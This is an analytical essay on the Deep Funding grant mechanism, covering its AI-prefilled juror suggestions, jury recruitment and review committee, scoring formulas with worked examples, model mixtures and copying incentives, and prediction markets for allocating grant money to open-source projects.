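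Beside each pair, Verdict shows which project an AI model called Nalla-1 would choose, with a multiplier and a short explanation. Niemerg wanted to give jurors a reference point they could accept or argue with. He first tried to simulate the ten most prolific jurors, but the simulations tended to choose whichever option came first and give round multipliers such as 5. So he calculated an answer to each pair from Gasquez's ranking, gave it to the language model, and instructed the model to disagree with it less than 10% of the time.

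Nalla-1's explanations are thus mostly arguments for a conclusion the model was given in advance. Jurors could easily mistake them for independent opinions. The suggestion may well reduce extreme multipliers, but it could also pull jurors towards Gasquez's ranking on close pairs, where human judgment is most useful. That would make any allocator model that resembled the ranking look better than it is. Niemerg doesn't say how often jurors followed the suggestion. Showing it only after jurors had answered, and then letting them revise, would keep the benefit and show how much it sways them.

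Verdict gives maintainers a table of their dependencies with weights already filled in by the AI process described earlier. A maintainer reviews the sorted list and corrects four to seven entries, instead of comparing perhaps 70 dependencies in pairs. Several maintainers said the AI had found the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. One maintainer gave considerably more weight to the dependencies ranked second and fourth because of their role in upcoming protocol work, which the AI had no information about.

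Most numbers in a finished table are still the AI's. The table doesn't distinguish weights the maintainer checked and accepted from weights the maintainer never looked at. Niemerg also intended the weights as opening prices in the prediction market, so the market and the human answers meant to settle it start from the same estimates. Contest entrants noticed this, and one in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* recommends keeping the seed weights as the main starting point.

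### Too few jurors

Niemerg launched Verdict publicly in December 2025, and Buterin and an Ethereum Foundation account reposted the launch. Many people visited, about 50 logged in, and roughly 20 finished all the questions. At ten comparisons each, those 20 people made about 200 comparisons, the same as the operators' figure for seed projects.

Some obstacles were technical. The first login could take ten seconds, and some people had no ENS name. But *Lessons from Building Verdict* identifies motivation as the main problem, because very few of the people who found the app on their own completed it. Most of the data came from jurors whom Devansh Mehta, who leads the programme, had contacted personally. Almost all the dependency data came from sessions in which he talked through the choices with a maintainer, in person or on a call. Those sessions gave the best data, but they depend on one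 person's time, and his presence may have influenced the answers.

Each juror in the round makes ten comparisons and answers three originality questions. At 2 to 20 minutes each, these take between 26 minutes and more than four hours in total. The operators acknowledge that jurors volunteer this time for nothing except social recognition, but model builders, who predict the jurors' expert judgments, can win prizes, receive money to trade with and keep their profits.

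Niemerg proposes withholding money from each project until someone associated with it has completed the questions. For GG24 this could bring in up to 98 jurors, almost five times the number who finished, and many would know their part of the field well. But all of them would have a financial interest in the result. This conflict of interest is milder when maintainers divide money among their project's dependencies, because the project passes that money on anyway. The rule would therefore be easier to defend if it covered only dependencies.

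The organisers could also pay jurors. Gasquez suggests rewarding maintainers for their comparisons. *The Pairwise Paradigm* warns that payment can attract people who care only about the money, and instead proposes digital collectibles that also count towards a juror's reputation. The recruitment figures suggest that recognition alone is a weak incentive for busy experts. A modest fee for invited jurors seems worth testing before the organisers build a reputation system.

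### The committee that accepts or rejects answers

A committee decides which GG24 answers count in settling the market, and it accepts only comparisons with strong written reasons. Its members are Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Mehta, and they can add someone if two of the three vote for it. The operators describe the arrangement as a stopgap and have asked for advice on a better one.

Some review is sensible because anyone with an ENS name can answer and one careless multiplier can shift a large share of the money. But explanations can mislead reviewers, since a knowledgeable developer may write only one line while a less informed juror can paraphrase Nalla-1's explanation. Committee members may also find reasons more convincing when they already agree with the conclusion. If they reject unusual answers more readily, the accepted data will show more agreement than the jury had.

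The members are also close to the outcome. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, one of the three groups whose repositories entered GG24 without checks. Mehta recruits jurors, helps maintainers answer and then votes on which answers count. There is no sign that any of them has acted improperly, but a mechanism meant to avoid central control gives these three people a veto over its human input.

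*The Pairwise Paradigm* criticises the organisers for responding to noisy multipliers with more gatekeeping instead of dropping the multiplier. Dropping it would remove one reason for the committee, though someone would still have to deal with spam and random answers. A statistical rule that reduces the influence of outliers can do part of that work without anyone reading the names or the reasons, and the organisers already use one in the market.

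One of the operators' measures of success is the share of answers accepted, but their update doesn't report it. They plan to publish the evaluations when the round ends. If they include the rejected answers, outsiders could recalculate the weights with and without those answers and see how much money the committee's choices redirected.

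## Scoring allocator models against the jury's answers

To score an allocator model, the trial-run contest took two projects that a juror had compared and checked the ratio between the model's weights against the ratio in the juror's answer. The penalty for each comparison was

(log x_B − log x_A − log r)²

Here x_A and x_B are the weights the model gives to projects A and B, and r is the juror's answer, written as the value of B divided by the value of A. If the juror preferred A, r is below 1. The model's score is the sum or average of these penalties over all the comparisons, and either one ranks the models in the same order. A lower score is better, and a model that matched every answer exactly would score zero.

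### A worked example

Suppose the jury has made a single comparison, in which a juror said that A is worth 4 times as much as B. Then r is 1/4. Two models have each divided the credit among A, B and a third project, C:

| | A | B | C | Model's ratio of A to B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.16 |

With natural logarithms, Model 1's penalty is (−1.609 + 0.916 + 1.386)² = 0.693² = 0.48, and Model 2's is (−2.996 + 1.204 + 1.386)², or about 0.16. Model 2 has the lower penalty because its ratio of 6 differs from the juror's 4 by a factor of 1.5, while Model 1's ratio of 2 differs by a factor of 2.

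The logarithms make the penalty depend on the factor by which a model is wrong. Without them, the winner could depend on whether the question compared A to B or B to A. Suppose a juror puts A at 4 times B, one model puts it at 2 times, and another puts it at 8 times. Measured as A over B, the first model misses by 2 and the second by 4. Measured as B over A, the first misses by 0.25 and the second by 0.125. Both models are off by a factor of two, so with logarithms both get a penalty of 0.48 in either direction.

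Logarithms also compress the wide range of possible answers. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) reports that the trial's voting tool accepted multipliers from 1 to 1,024, and the natural logarithm of 1,024 is about 6.9.

Even the best possible score in the trial run was far from zero. One entrant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* searched for the 45 weights that minimised the formula on 374 of the published comparisons, and the average penalty was still 4.22. Its square root is 2.05, which corresponds to missing a juror's answer by a factor of nearly eight, though extreme answers push this figure up. The penalty on those comparisons could go no lower because the jurors contradicted one another. A score is therefore useful mainly for comparing models tested on the same answers.

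### Weights that never enter the score

The calculation above doesn't use C's weight. Model 2 could raise C from 0.65 to 0.965 and cut A to 0.03 and B to 0.005. The ratio of A to B would still be 6 and the penalty 0.16, but A would lose 90% of its money.

The same is true of any repository that no juror compared. If a model changes that repository's weight, it has to multiply all its other weights by some number *k* so that the total stays at 1. For every pair that the jury did compare,

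log(*k* × x_B) − log(*k* × x_A) = log x_B − log x_A

so *k* cancels out and the score stays the same.

A project's weight can also be poorly constrained even though jurors have compared the project with others. If they compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, the score depends on the ratio within each pair but not on how the model divides money between the pairs. Linking 98 seed projects into a single group takes at least 97 comparisons. The GG24 operators had about 200 when they wrote their update, so those comparisons could have linked all the projects.

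Linking the 3,677 dependency weights under 83 parents takes at least 3,594 comparisons, but the operators had only 240 judgments. Even if every judgment had compared two dependencies that appeared in no other judgment, the jury would have covered only 480 of the weights, or 13%.

Builders have a reason to weigh the other 87% carefully only because they don't know which ones the jury will look at. If every pair is equally likely to come up, a model's expected score is proportional to its total penalty over all possible pairs, so the best strategy is to weigh every project carefully. That incentive weakens when the sample is easier to predict, such as when Verdict asks jurors to start with the three most valuable repositories.

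### Squared error, Huber loss and Bradley–Terry

Squaring penalizes large misses very heavily. Suppose the weights that best fit all the jury's answers put one project at 1.8 times another, which was the median ratio in Niemerg's analysis of the trial data. A juror's answer of 5 then differs from the weights by log(5/1.8), or 1.02, which adds a penalty of 1.04. An answer of 999, which one juror gave about Solidity and Remix, differs by 6.32 and adds 39.9. Because the extreme answer adds about 38 times as much as the ordinary one, anyone fitting weights to the data can reduce the total penalty by moving the weights a long way towards it.

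In his entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez reported testing how much individual jurors affected the results. He used the contest's method to derive weights from the 407 published comparisons, then repeated the calculation leaving out one juror at a time. Leaving out one juror's 17 comparisons, about 4% of the data, changed the projects' scores by 33.5% on average. Leaving out the next most influential juror's 23 comparisons changed the scores by only 5.5%.

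Huber loss is a standard way to limit this kind of influence. It squares small errors but lets the penalty for large ones grow in a straight line. If *u* is the error before squaring and *δ* is the threshold between small and large, the penalty is

- ½*u*² when *u* is between −*δ* and *δ*
- *δ* × (|*u*| − ½*δ*) otherwise

With a threshold of 1, the penalty is 0.52 for the answer of 5 and 5.82 for the answer of 999, about 11 times as much. Yet both answers have the same influence on the fitted weights, because that influence depends on how fast the penalty rises as the weights get further from an answer, and this rate is constant beyond the threshold. Under squared error, the 999 has about six times as much influence as the 5.

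Huber loss requires someone to choose a threshold for treating an answer as extreme. With a threshold of 1, an answer is extreme if it differs from the fitted ratio by a factor of more than about 2.7. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* used 1 and suggested adjusting it within a range of 0.5 to 2.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by using only which project the juror chose. If the fitted ratio is 1.8, it predicts that a juror will choose the stronger project 64% of the time. A juror who does so adds the same penalty of 0.44 (minus the logarithm of 0.64) whether the juror's multiplier is 5 or 999. But Bradley–Terry doesn't penalize a model for exaggerating the winner's lead. In the worked example, a model that gave A 100 times the weight of B would score better than both Model 1 and Model 2, although the juror's multiplier was only 4.

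(Contest entrants often say "Bradley–Terry" when they mean a version that does use the multipliers. One team points out that the ordinary model is built for probabilities, and that the version it used is the same as ridge regression on the logarithms, meaning a squared-error fit that also discourages extreme weights.)

The three rules also give different results when the jury is divided. Suppose again that 72% of jurors prefer A, 28% prefer B, and everyone gives a multiplier of 5. The last column shows the ratio of A to B that each rule would produce.

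| Rule | Cost of the 999-fold answer compared with the 5-fold one | Fitted ratio for the divided jury |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 38 times | 2.0 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 11 times | 3.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | The same | 2.6 |

The two camps largely cancel out under squared error. Huber loss caps the influence of the minority's answers because they are far from the fitted ratio, so the ratio can move closer to the majority's 5. A funder who adopts Huber loss to stop a few jurors from exaggerating could therefore get a more unequal payout than under squared error.

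### What the choice did in practice

Something like this may have happened in the trial run. Gasquez says in his notes on Deep Funding that the formula for combining jury answers greatly affects what projects and builders receive. His example is the EIPs repository, which holds proposals for changing Ethereum. Under Huber loss, it got about 30% of the total weight, which jurors did not find reasonable.

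The entrant who fitted 374 comparisons by squared error got 16.8% for the same repository. On a pot of $350,000, the difference would be about $46,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 16.8% figure comes from the training data alone and the extra comparisons could account for some of the gap. But the gap is in the direction we would expect from the divided-jury example.

According to Yeung and colleagues, the organisers chose Huber loss for the prediction market while keeping squared error for the contest on Pond. A builder who entered the same weights in both was aiming at two different targets derived from the same jury. Since the contest's winning model divided the money among projects, the 30% for EIPs probably affected only the traders. In GG24, market prices set the grants, so the rule that settles the market also affects projects, because traders base their prices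 on the result they expect it to produce.

| Exercise | What the organisers compare forecasts with | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| GG23 forecasting challenge | The grants that projects actually received | Root mean squared error |
| Trial-run contest | Each juror's answer | Squared error of the log-ratios |
| Trial-run market | Weights fitted to the jury's answers | Huber loss for the fitting; traders gain or lose by the result |
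| GG24 contest, top level | Weights fitted to the jury's answers | Huber loss for the fitting, then the sum of absolute errors (according to later entrants) |

The GG23 challenge was the simplest case because each project had one correct answer. Gasquez won it with an error of 0.016, according to Gitcoin's *gg23 predictive funding challenge retrospective*. In the other three, the organisers had to decide how to reconcile jurors who disagreed.

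Entrants describe the GG24 contest's scoring in two ways. An early entrant wrote that it scored weights directly against the jurors' ratios, using Huber loss. Later write-ups in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* say that the organisers first fit reference weights to the jury's answers, then add up the distance between each of a model's weights and its reference weight. Either the rule changed or the early entrant misunderstood it.

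The two-step version would reward different kinds of accuracy than the trial-run formula. If a small library has a reference weight of 0.001 and a model gives it 0.01, this adds 0.009 to the sum of absolute errors. A leading project with a reference weight of 0.10 and a model weight of 0.12 adds 0.02, more than twice as much, although the model's weight is ten times too high for the library and only 20% too high for the leading project. Under squared error on log-ratios, the library would add 5.3 and the leading project 0.03. The GG24 rule therefore gives builders little reason to get small projects right.

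The sum of absolute errors has the advantage of being easy to interpret, since half of it is the share of the money that would go to different projects than under the reference weights. One entrant's model scored 0.477 in the entrant's own tests, which would mean about 24% of the money went to different projects.

No fitting method, including the two-step rule, can work out a reference weight for a repository the jury never compared. Another entrant found that some of the 98 repositories were missing from the available comparisons. If the full jury data don't cover them either, the organisers would have to leave them out of the score or assign their weights by some convention.

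In *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, Gasquez would like a scoring formula that depends only on the ratio within each pair, copes with outliers, has no adjustable settings, and penalises a lopsided result when the jury is split. Squared error on log-ratios has no settings but handles outliers badly, while Huber loss handles them better but needs a threshold.

He tentatively suggests using either log-loss, the Bradley–Terry penalty, or the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of a choice and the outcome (1 if the juror made that choice, 0 if not). The Brier score for a single answer can't exceed 1, so one juror can't dominate the total as the 999-fold answer did. Neither score uses the multiplier, which the GG24 operators wanted to keep.

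Gasquez also asks for a clearer process for deciding who picks the formula and why. As a simple first step, the organisers could fix the formula before collecting answers and, when the round ends, publish what each project would have received under the alternatives. This would take almost no extra work, because the jury data would be the same.

### Which answers builders can see

If builders could see every answer before submitting, they could fit their weights to those answers and score well without learning anything about the remaining projects. The trial run therefore split the comparisons into three parts. Builders received the first part, the training comparisons, with the answers. The second part was used to compute the public leaderboard scores while the contest was open. The third part, the held-out comparisons, stayed secret and determined the final ranking.

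The first two parts were the 407 published comparisons and the third was the 221 private ones. This 65% to 35% split is close to the "66-33" that one team mentions in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. The team adds that each juror's answers were divided in about the same proportions, so a builder could learn a juror's habits from the published answers and expect them to hold in the private ones. Before the contest closed, the organisers added the public leaderboard's answers to the training data. After that, a high place on the leaderboard could mean only that a model had been fitted to those answers.

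The held-out comparisons exposed at least one such model, a graph neural network, which learns from the links between items. It had reached the top ten on the public leaderboard but earned no points in the final ranking, and its builder concluded that it had learned the peculiarities of the visible answers.

Yet 221 comparisons are few for scoring models, especially under squared error. If one of them is a 999-fold answer, a model that predicts a ratio of 10 for that pair gets a penalty of 21.2, while one that predicts 1.8 gets 39.9. The first model gains 18.7 from a single lucky guess. To gain as much from ordinary answers, it would have to predict 18 fivefold answers perfectly where the second model predicted 1.8. The jurors also provide little check on one another. Gasquez counted 321 different pairs in the 407 visible comparisons, and 252 of those pairs had been judged by only one juror.

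Gasquez wants the formula to use all the jury's answers, including those released for training in the trial run. The organisers could do this fairly by publishing no answers until the contest closes. Builders would then have no jury answers to learn from, but this may not matter much. Gasquez's entry relied on comparisons made by nine language models. It held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest without any jury data, and adding the jurors' comparisons did not improve its score there.

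GG24 still has a public leaderboard, but the organisers keep changing what it measures. As new jury answers arrive, they use some to update the leaderboard and hold back the rest for the final ranking.

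## Combining models and paying their builders

Buterin proposed combining several allocator models instead of letting the best-scoring one decide the whole payout. A program looks for the mixture of submitted lists that best fits the jury's comparisons, and the organisers use that mixture as the final weights. Each builder's share of the prize money equals their list's share of the mixture.

A project's weight in the mixture is

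*s*₁ × (its weight in list 1) + *s*₂ × (its weight in list 2) + …

where no share *s* is negative and the shares sum to 1. The program adjusts the shares until the total penalty over all the jury's comparisons is as low as possible. Because the weights in every list sum to 1, the weights in the mixture do too.

In a toy run, Buterin mixed a list from Claude, Anthropic's language model, with one from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The best fit used a weight of 0.199 for Claude's list and 0.801 for DeepSeek's. If two builders had entered those lists, they would have received about $6,000 and $24,000 of a $30,000 prize.

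### Mixing two models

In the earlier example, a juror said that A was worth 4 times as much as B. Model 1 put the ratio at 2 and Model 2 put it at 6. A mixture of 0.2 of Model 1 and 0.8 of Model 2 matches the juror exactly:

| | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × Model 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | |
| 0.8 × Model 2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.52 | |
| Mixture | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 4 |

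Model 1 had a higher penalty than Model 2 (0.48 against 0.16), but its builder still earns a fifth of the prize because the two models are wrong in opposite directions. A builder's share therefore measures how much their model adds to the others rather than how accurate it is alone.

C gets 60% of the $170,000 pot, or $102,000. Model 1 alone would have given it $68,000, and Model 2 alone $110,500. No juror compared C with anything, so the mixture's perfect score is not evidence for any of these figures.

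### When several mixtures fit equally well

Several mixtures can tie for the best fit. Suppose a third model gives A 0.25, B 0.05 and C 0.70, so its ratio of A to B is 5. One-ninth of Model 1 and eight-ninths of Model 3 also produce a ratio of exactly 4, without using Model 2. Any blend of this mixture and the earlier one fits just as well. Model 3 is the most accurate of the three, yet its builder could receive anything from nothing to 89% of the prize, and C's weight could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.67, depending on which of these mixtures the program stops at.

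Ties like this are likely with many lists and few comparisons to tell them apart. Gasquez suggests in his notes on Deep Funding that organisers choose and reward models using only a few well-tested pairs. That would reduce the noise in each answer, but it would make ties more common if the organisers also paid builders by their share of a mixture. They would then need a published rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the most even shares.

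A tie can also occur between two very different mixtures, with only worse ones in between. Suppose jurors consider A and B equally valuable, and C and D equally valuable. One model gives A and B equal weight but gives C ten times D's weight. The other gives C and D equal weight but gives A ten times B's weight. If B and D have the same weights in both lists, an even mixture gets both ratios wrong by a factor of 5.5, for a total penalty of 5.8. The penalty falls to 5.2 with about 96% of either model and 4% of the other. Because these two mixtures tie, the program's choice between them is arbitrary, but it determines which builder gets nearly all the prize.

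Averaging the logarithms of the weights, then rescaling them to sum to 1, avoids this second kind of tie. Each error then changes linearly with the shares, so the total squared error can't have two separate low points. But this method also changes how much each builder is paid. With Models 1 and 2, Model 1's share would rise from 20% to 37%, even though the jury's answer and both lists are unchanged.

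There is a little evidence that logarithmic mixing works in practice. In his trial-run entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez reports trying four ways of adjusting his finished weights. Only logarithmic mixing of several of his lists improved his final score.

### Does copying pay?

One argument for the mixture is that copying a list earns nothing. This is true for a builder who enters the same list under several names. If Model 2 appears ten times, the ten copies together still receive 0.8 of the prize, and the final weights stay the same.

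A builder who copies someone else's list can still take money from its author, because the fit is equally good whether the original gets all of the 0.8, half of it or none. Paying whoever submitted the list first would solve this. The organisers made copying harder by letting builders wait until submissions closed to post their write-ups, so that rivals couldn't use their methods.

Slightly altered copies are a bigger problem. Suppose an honest list gives A 0.30, B 0.10 and C 0.60. Its ratio of 3 between A and B is what a very large jury would settle on, but the few answers in the sample happen to give 4. A copier enters two altered versions, one with B at 0.15 (a ratio of 2) and one with B at 0.06 (a ratio of 5), and adjusts C to keep the totals at 1.

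If the program mixes the original with the second copy, the best fit is 37.5% of the original and 62.5% of the copy. The copier then wins most of the prize with a less accurate list. Because the copier entered one version on each side of the original, they didn't need to know which way the sample would lean. The program could also mix the two copies and leave out the original.

More jury answers would help only partly. With a very large sample, the original would fit on its own, but a mix of 44% of the first copy and 56% of the second would reproduce it exactly, so the organisers would still need a rule that favours the original.

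With real lists, a copier could alter dozens of weights this way. In ordinary least-squares fitting, each meaningless list added to a blend reduces the squared error by roughly 1/*n* on average, where *n* is the number of answers. Twenty meaningless lists would reduce the error by about 9% on the trial run's 221 held-out comparisons and about 40% on 50 answers. The ban on negative shares limits this, but a copier can get around the ban by entering each alteration in both directions.

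Organisers could limit the damage by using half of the answers to choose the shares and the other half to test them. Removing near-copies would be harder, because many honest entries resemble one another. In GG24, the organisers gave everyone the same baseline weights. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes one entrant who multiplied them by hand-chosen factors, with listed values from 0.85 to 1.40, and another who raised each weight to a power greater than 1. If the prizes had depended on mixture shares, someone would have had to decide whether those changes were original work.

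### What a single prize encourages

Choosing one winner is much simpler than mixing models, since anyone can check which model has the lowest penalty. In the A, B, C example, Model 2 would win everything, and A would receive six times as much as B even though the only juror said four times as much. When the leading scores are close, a few juror answers can change the entire payout, whereas a mixture usually changes gradually.

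One team in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* objected that the trial run's payout would depend on which comparisons were in the test set. The team also found that the organisers hadn't split some jurors' answers in the promised two-to-one ratio. One juror had eight answers in the training data and two in the test data, while another's were split about evenly. The team argued that a neutral mechanism shouldn't leave room for suspicion of manipulation, though it didn't allege any.

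A single prize also gives builders a reason to submit weights they don't believe. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, explain this with two people forecasting whether an event will happen. The first believes the probability is 80%, and the second reports 90%. If the first forecaster reports 80%, that forecast wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the forecaster believes has a 20% chance. A report of 95% would win if the event does happen, which the forecaster believes has an 80% chance.

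Exaggeration pays when only first place matters, but it would lower both forecasters' expected earnings if they were paid according to a suitable score. In 2017, the data-science platform Kaggle hosted a contest to predict US college basketball games. The winner said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

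Deep Funding asks for ratios, so the best dishonest answer may differ only slightly from the honest one. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of three forecasters predicting a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A forecaster who moves slightly below 0.5 wins whenever the number is below that new forecast, which is almost half the time. Moving all the way to 0 would reduce the chance to a quarter. Similarly, a builder who believes A should be put at 4 times B, but expects many rivals to say the same, could do better with 3.5 or 5.

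The paper proves that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule without chance can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. It proposes a lottery instead. With *n* entrants, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where scores lie between 0 and 1 and higher is better. An entrant's own report affects only his or her own score, so reporting honestly maximises the chance of winning.

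The drawback of the lottery is that the best entrant usually loses. With *n* entries, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, which is less than 7% for the trial run's 30 entries. Organisers could use the lottery only to award the prize and combine the lists in some other way, so that the winner wouldn't control the grants. But they would still have to tell good model builders that the prize will probably go to someone with a worse model.

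If each forecast has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, the best entrant becomes almost certain to win as the number of forecasts grows. This is guaranteed only if the forecasts are independent, and Deep Funding's comparisons aren't. A builder who learns that one juror strongly prefers Solidity should expect it to do well in other comparisons too. Both lotteries also need scores with upper and lower limits, so the organisers would have to cap the squared log-ratio penalty or switch to something like the Brier score.

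Buterin's mixture doesn't guarantee honesty either, as the altered copies show. But a builder can earn something without finishing first, so gambling on first place is less attractive than it would be with a single prize.

### What the pilots paid for

The organisers described the payout differently at different times. According to the project's page on Karma, a site where grant recipients report their progress, the one model that best matched the jury would allocate the $170,000. Deep Funding's website referred to the "model(s)" that matched best, which left the number open. In a call for entries in late May 2025, the organisers promised to combine the most accurate models and divide the $30,000 set aside for builders in proportion, so an entry that made up 30% of the combination would earn 30% of that money.

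In the trial run, the operators used the winning model alone. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* doesn't explain the change. So no pilot has tested Buterin's mixture as a way to set grants or pay builders, although entrants such as Gasquez blended lists within their own submissions. The organisers could still find out how much the decision mattered by fitting a mixture of the 30 entries to some of the jury's answers and comparing it with the winner on the rest.

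Builders could also win money for their write-ups, not only for accuracy. To qualify for the $30,000 pool, they had to publish a detailed write-up, with extra points for open code and reproducible results. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the organisers announced awards of $2,000 each for five write-ups, which reviewers judged mainly on insight rather than on the model's performance. The organisers awarded separate prizes for the leaderboard but didn't publish those amounts in the announcement. Gitcoin reports a prize pool of $25,000. If that covered both kinds of prize, about $15,000 was left for accuracy.

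Niemerg received another $500 from outside the pool for simulating individual jurors with a language model. One reviewer called this "gaming the system" because the contest was supposed to produce a model of the repositories' weights. Another thought it would generalise better than training on so few answers. Reviewers also disagreed about Omniacs, a team that had experimented with dummy accounts and admitted to fitting its model to the public leaderboard. The team still won $2,000, partly because its description of what it had done was useful for designing future contests.

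Paying for write-ups seems sensible for an experiment, since the organisers can learn more from a failed model with a clear explanation than from a lucky winner. But it gives a committee discretion over money that a public formula could have divided. GG24 kept the arrangement, offering $10,000 for the best write-ups and denying any prize to builders who don't submit one. The organisers also advertised $20,000 for top places on the leaderboard but didn't make clear whether that included the $10,000.

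Write-ups don't remove the incentive to enter many different models and collect a prize for whichever does best. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the contest, and it was one of their reasons for moving to a prediction market, where builders earn money from their trades.

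## Using a prediction market in place of a contest

In 2025 the organisers began moving from contests to a prediction market, where people trade tokens whose final value depends on what the jury will conclude about a project. If a token pays a dollar times the weight the jury gives to go-ethereum, and it trades at 3.1 cents, traders on balance expect a weight of about 3.1%. The organisers use these prices as the weights for dividing the grant money.

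Yeung and colleagues were attracted to a market partly because it requires builders to back every prediction with money, which discourages them from submitting many different models. Someone who uses two accounts to bet both that a project is undervalued and that it is overvalued loses on one bet roughly what they gain on the other.

A market also lets people specialise. Contest entrants must submit a weight for every project, including ones they have never heard of, but a trader who knows cryptography libraries can bet on those alone. Traders can also bet more on the opinions they hold most strongly. Larger bets move prices further, so wealthier traders have more influence.

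Traders earn their profits from one another and from money the organisers supply for trading, so a new round doesn't need a new prize pool. Yeung and colleagues also expected far less manual work, but the savings haven't appeared so far. GG24 runs a contest alongside the market, partly to find good builders and give them money to trade with, and Gitcoin set aside $25,000 for it.

### The three markets

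In the market for seed projects, anyone can exchange $1 for a full set of 98 tokens, one per project, or return a full set for $1. At the end, each token pays its project's weight, as determined by the jury's answers. Because the weights sum to 1, a full set always pays $1.

A trader who expects the jury to give go-ethereum 5% can buy its token at 3.1 cents and hope to make 1.9 cents, a return of 61%. If the jury gives it only 2%, the trader loses 1.1 cents. Someone who thinks go-ethereum is overpriced can buy full sets, sell the go-ethereum tokens and keep the others.

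All the seed tokens pay out, so the jury still has to supply a weight for every project. Gasquez asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects according to the jury's weights. Yeung and colleagues reply that a small jury gives a noisy result. Traders bet before they know the answers, so they have to price the average of the results the jury might plausibly produce. For example, traders who couldn't foresee the 999-fold answer in Solidity's favour would have had no reason to price Solidity as high as that answer pushed it.

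The originality market also has to handle projects that jurors never score. Suppose jurors will score two of four projects. A dollar buys one claim on each project. A claim pays 50 cents if jurors score its project and nothing if they don't, so the four claims together always pay $1.

A trader can split the claim on project A into an UP token and a DOWN token. If jurors give A an originality score of 0.8, UP receives 80% of the claim's value and DOWN receives 20%. Suppose UP trades at 0.6 of a claim, but the trader expects a score of 0.8. The trader swaps the DOWN token for two-thirds of another UP token. There are then three kinds of outcome:

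- If jurors give A 0.8, the UP tokens pay 67 cents instead of the claim's 50, and the original dollar becomes $1.17.
- If jurors give A 0.5, the UP tokens pay 42 cents, and the trader ends up with 92 cents.
- If jurors don't score A, the UP tokens are worthless, but two of the other claims pay 50 cents each. The trader gets the dollar back, as if the bet had never happened.

The dependency markets work the same way, except that a claim splits into one token for each dependency instead of UP and DOWN. If the jury reviews the dependencies of *c* projects, a claim on any of those projects pays 1/*c* of a dollar, and each dependency's token pays that amount times its jury weight. If checkpointz were one of three projects reviewed, the token for dynamic-ssz, which has 59% of the credit, would pay $0.59/3, or about 20 cents.

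### Why traders should price projects that nobody checks

Yeung and colleagues compare traders to students who have to study the whole course because they don't know which topics will be on the exam. The payoffs make this more precise. Suppose there are *n* projects and jurors score *s* of them at random. The chance that they score a particular project is *s*/*n*, and its claim then pays 1/*s*. If UP trades at *q* and a trader expects a score of *o*, the expected gain on one UP token is

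(*s*/*n*) × (1/*s*) × (*o* − *q*) = (*o* − *q*)/*n*

A mispriced token would offer the same expected gain whether jurors scored 10 projects or 50, though the gain would be less certain if they scored fewer. Traders should therefore correct every price they disagree with, and the price of an unscored project should end up near the score jurors would have given it.

The *n* in the formula is a problem for specialists. With 98 projects, a claim on any one of them is worth about a cent on average, so a trader who wants a $100 position in a single project has to buy $9,800 of full sets. Most of that money is safe, but it stays locked up until the market settles. Trading between claims and ordinary currency would let specialists sell the claims they don't want, but Yeung and colleagues see no need to fund it. This works against their aim of letting people trade only on what they know.

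The argument also depends on how the organisers choose which projects to check. The same proposal that describes random checks would have the jury review items whose prices are volatile, or whose review someone has paid for. Suppose traders think a project's originality is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If it is 0.5, supporters of its dependencies are more likely to pay for a review, so the chance of a check is 60%, compared with 20% if it is 0.9. Traders only win or lose when a check happens, so they would price the score at

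(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.6

The project would keep 60% of its money instead of 70%, even though no trader made a mistake. Items whose prices barely move have the opposite problem, because traders earn nothing by correcting a price if nobody expects the item to be checked.

Yeung and colleagues expect paid reviews to be rare because the threat of one should deter manipulation. That would keep the distortion small for most projects. A cleaner solution would be to settle trades only on randomly selected reviews and use requested reviews only to correct the grants.

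In practice, GG24's checks weren't random either. The dependency answers came mostly from Mehta's sessions with maintainers, so people who knew his contacts could guess which projects were likely to be checked. According to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the organisers also published the jury's dependency weights for checkpointz, prysm and hardhat about a week before that contest ended. This helped contest entrants, but it also showed anyone still trading what some tokens would probably pay.

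Yeung and colleagues also assume that hiding the jurors' identities will keep their biases out of the prices, but this only removes biases that differ from one juror to the next. Traders can still guess that a jury of Ethereum developers will favour core protocol work, and can confirm this from hundreds of public answers from the trial run.

### Sixteen films and one judge

Clément Lesaege, who co-wrote the market proposal, is also chief technology officer of Kleros, an online arbitration service. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes an experiment in which people trade on how much Lesaege would like each of 16 films. He watches only five, and bets on the other 11 settle with no profit or loss.

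The task is easier than Deep Funding's because there is only one judge, so no one else can outvote or contradict him, and traders can study his published ratings of other films. He also gives percentile scores, which have a fixed meaning, unlike the jurors' multipliers. A 65 means that he liked the film more than 65% of those he has rated.

Lesaege will watch the three films with the highest prices, one random film, and one he picks himself. Kleros writes that nobody knows in advance which five he will watch, but everyone can see which three have the highest prices. A trader who bets against an overrated film may push it out of the top three, and then the bet will probably be void. Lesaege is also unlikely to watch a film that starts with a low price, so traders have little reason to find out whether he would love it.

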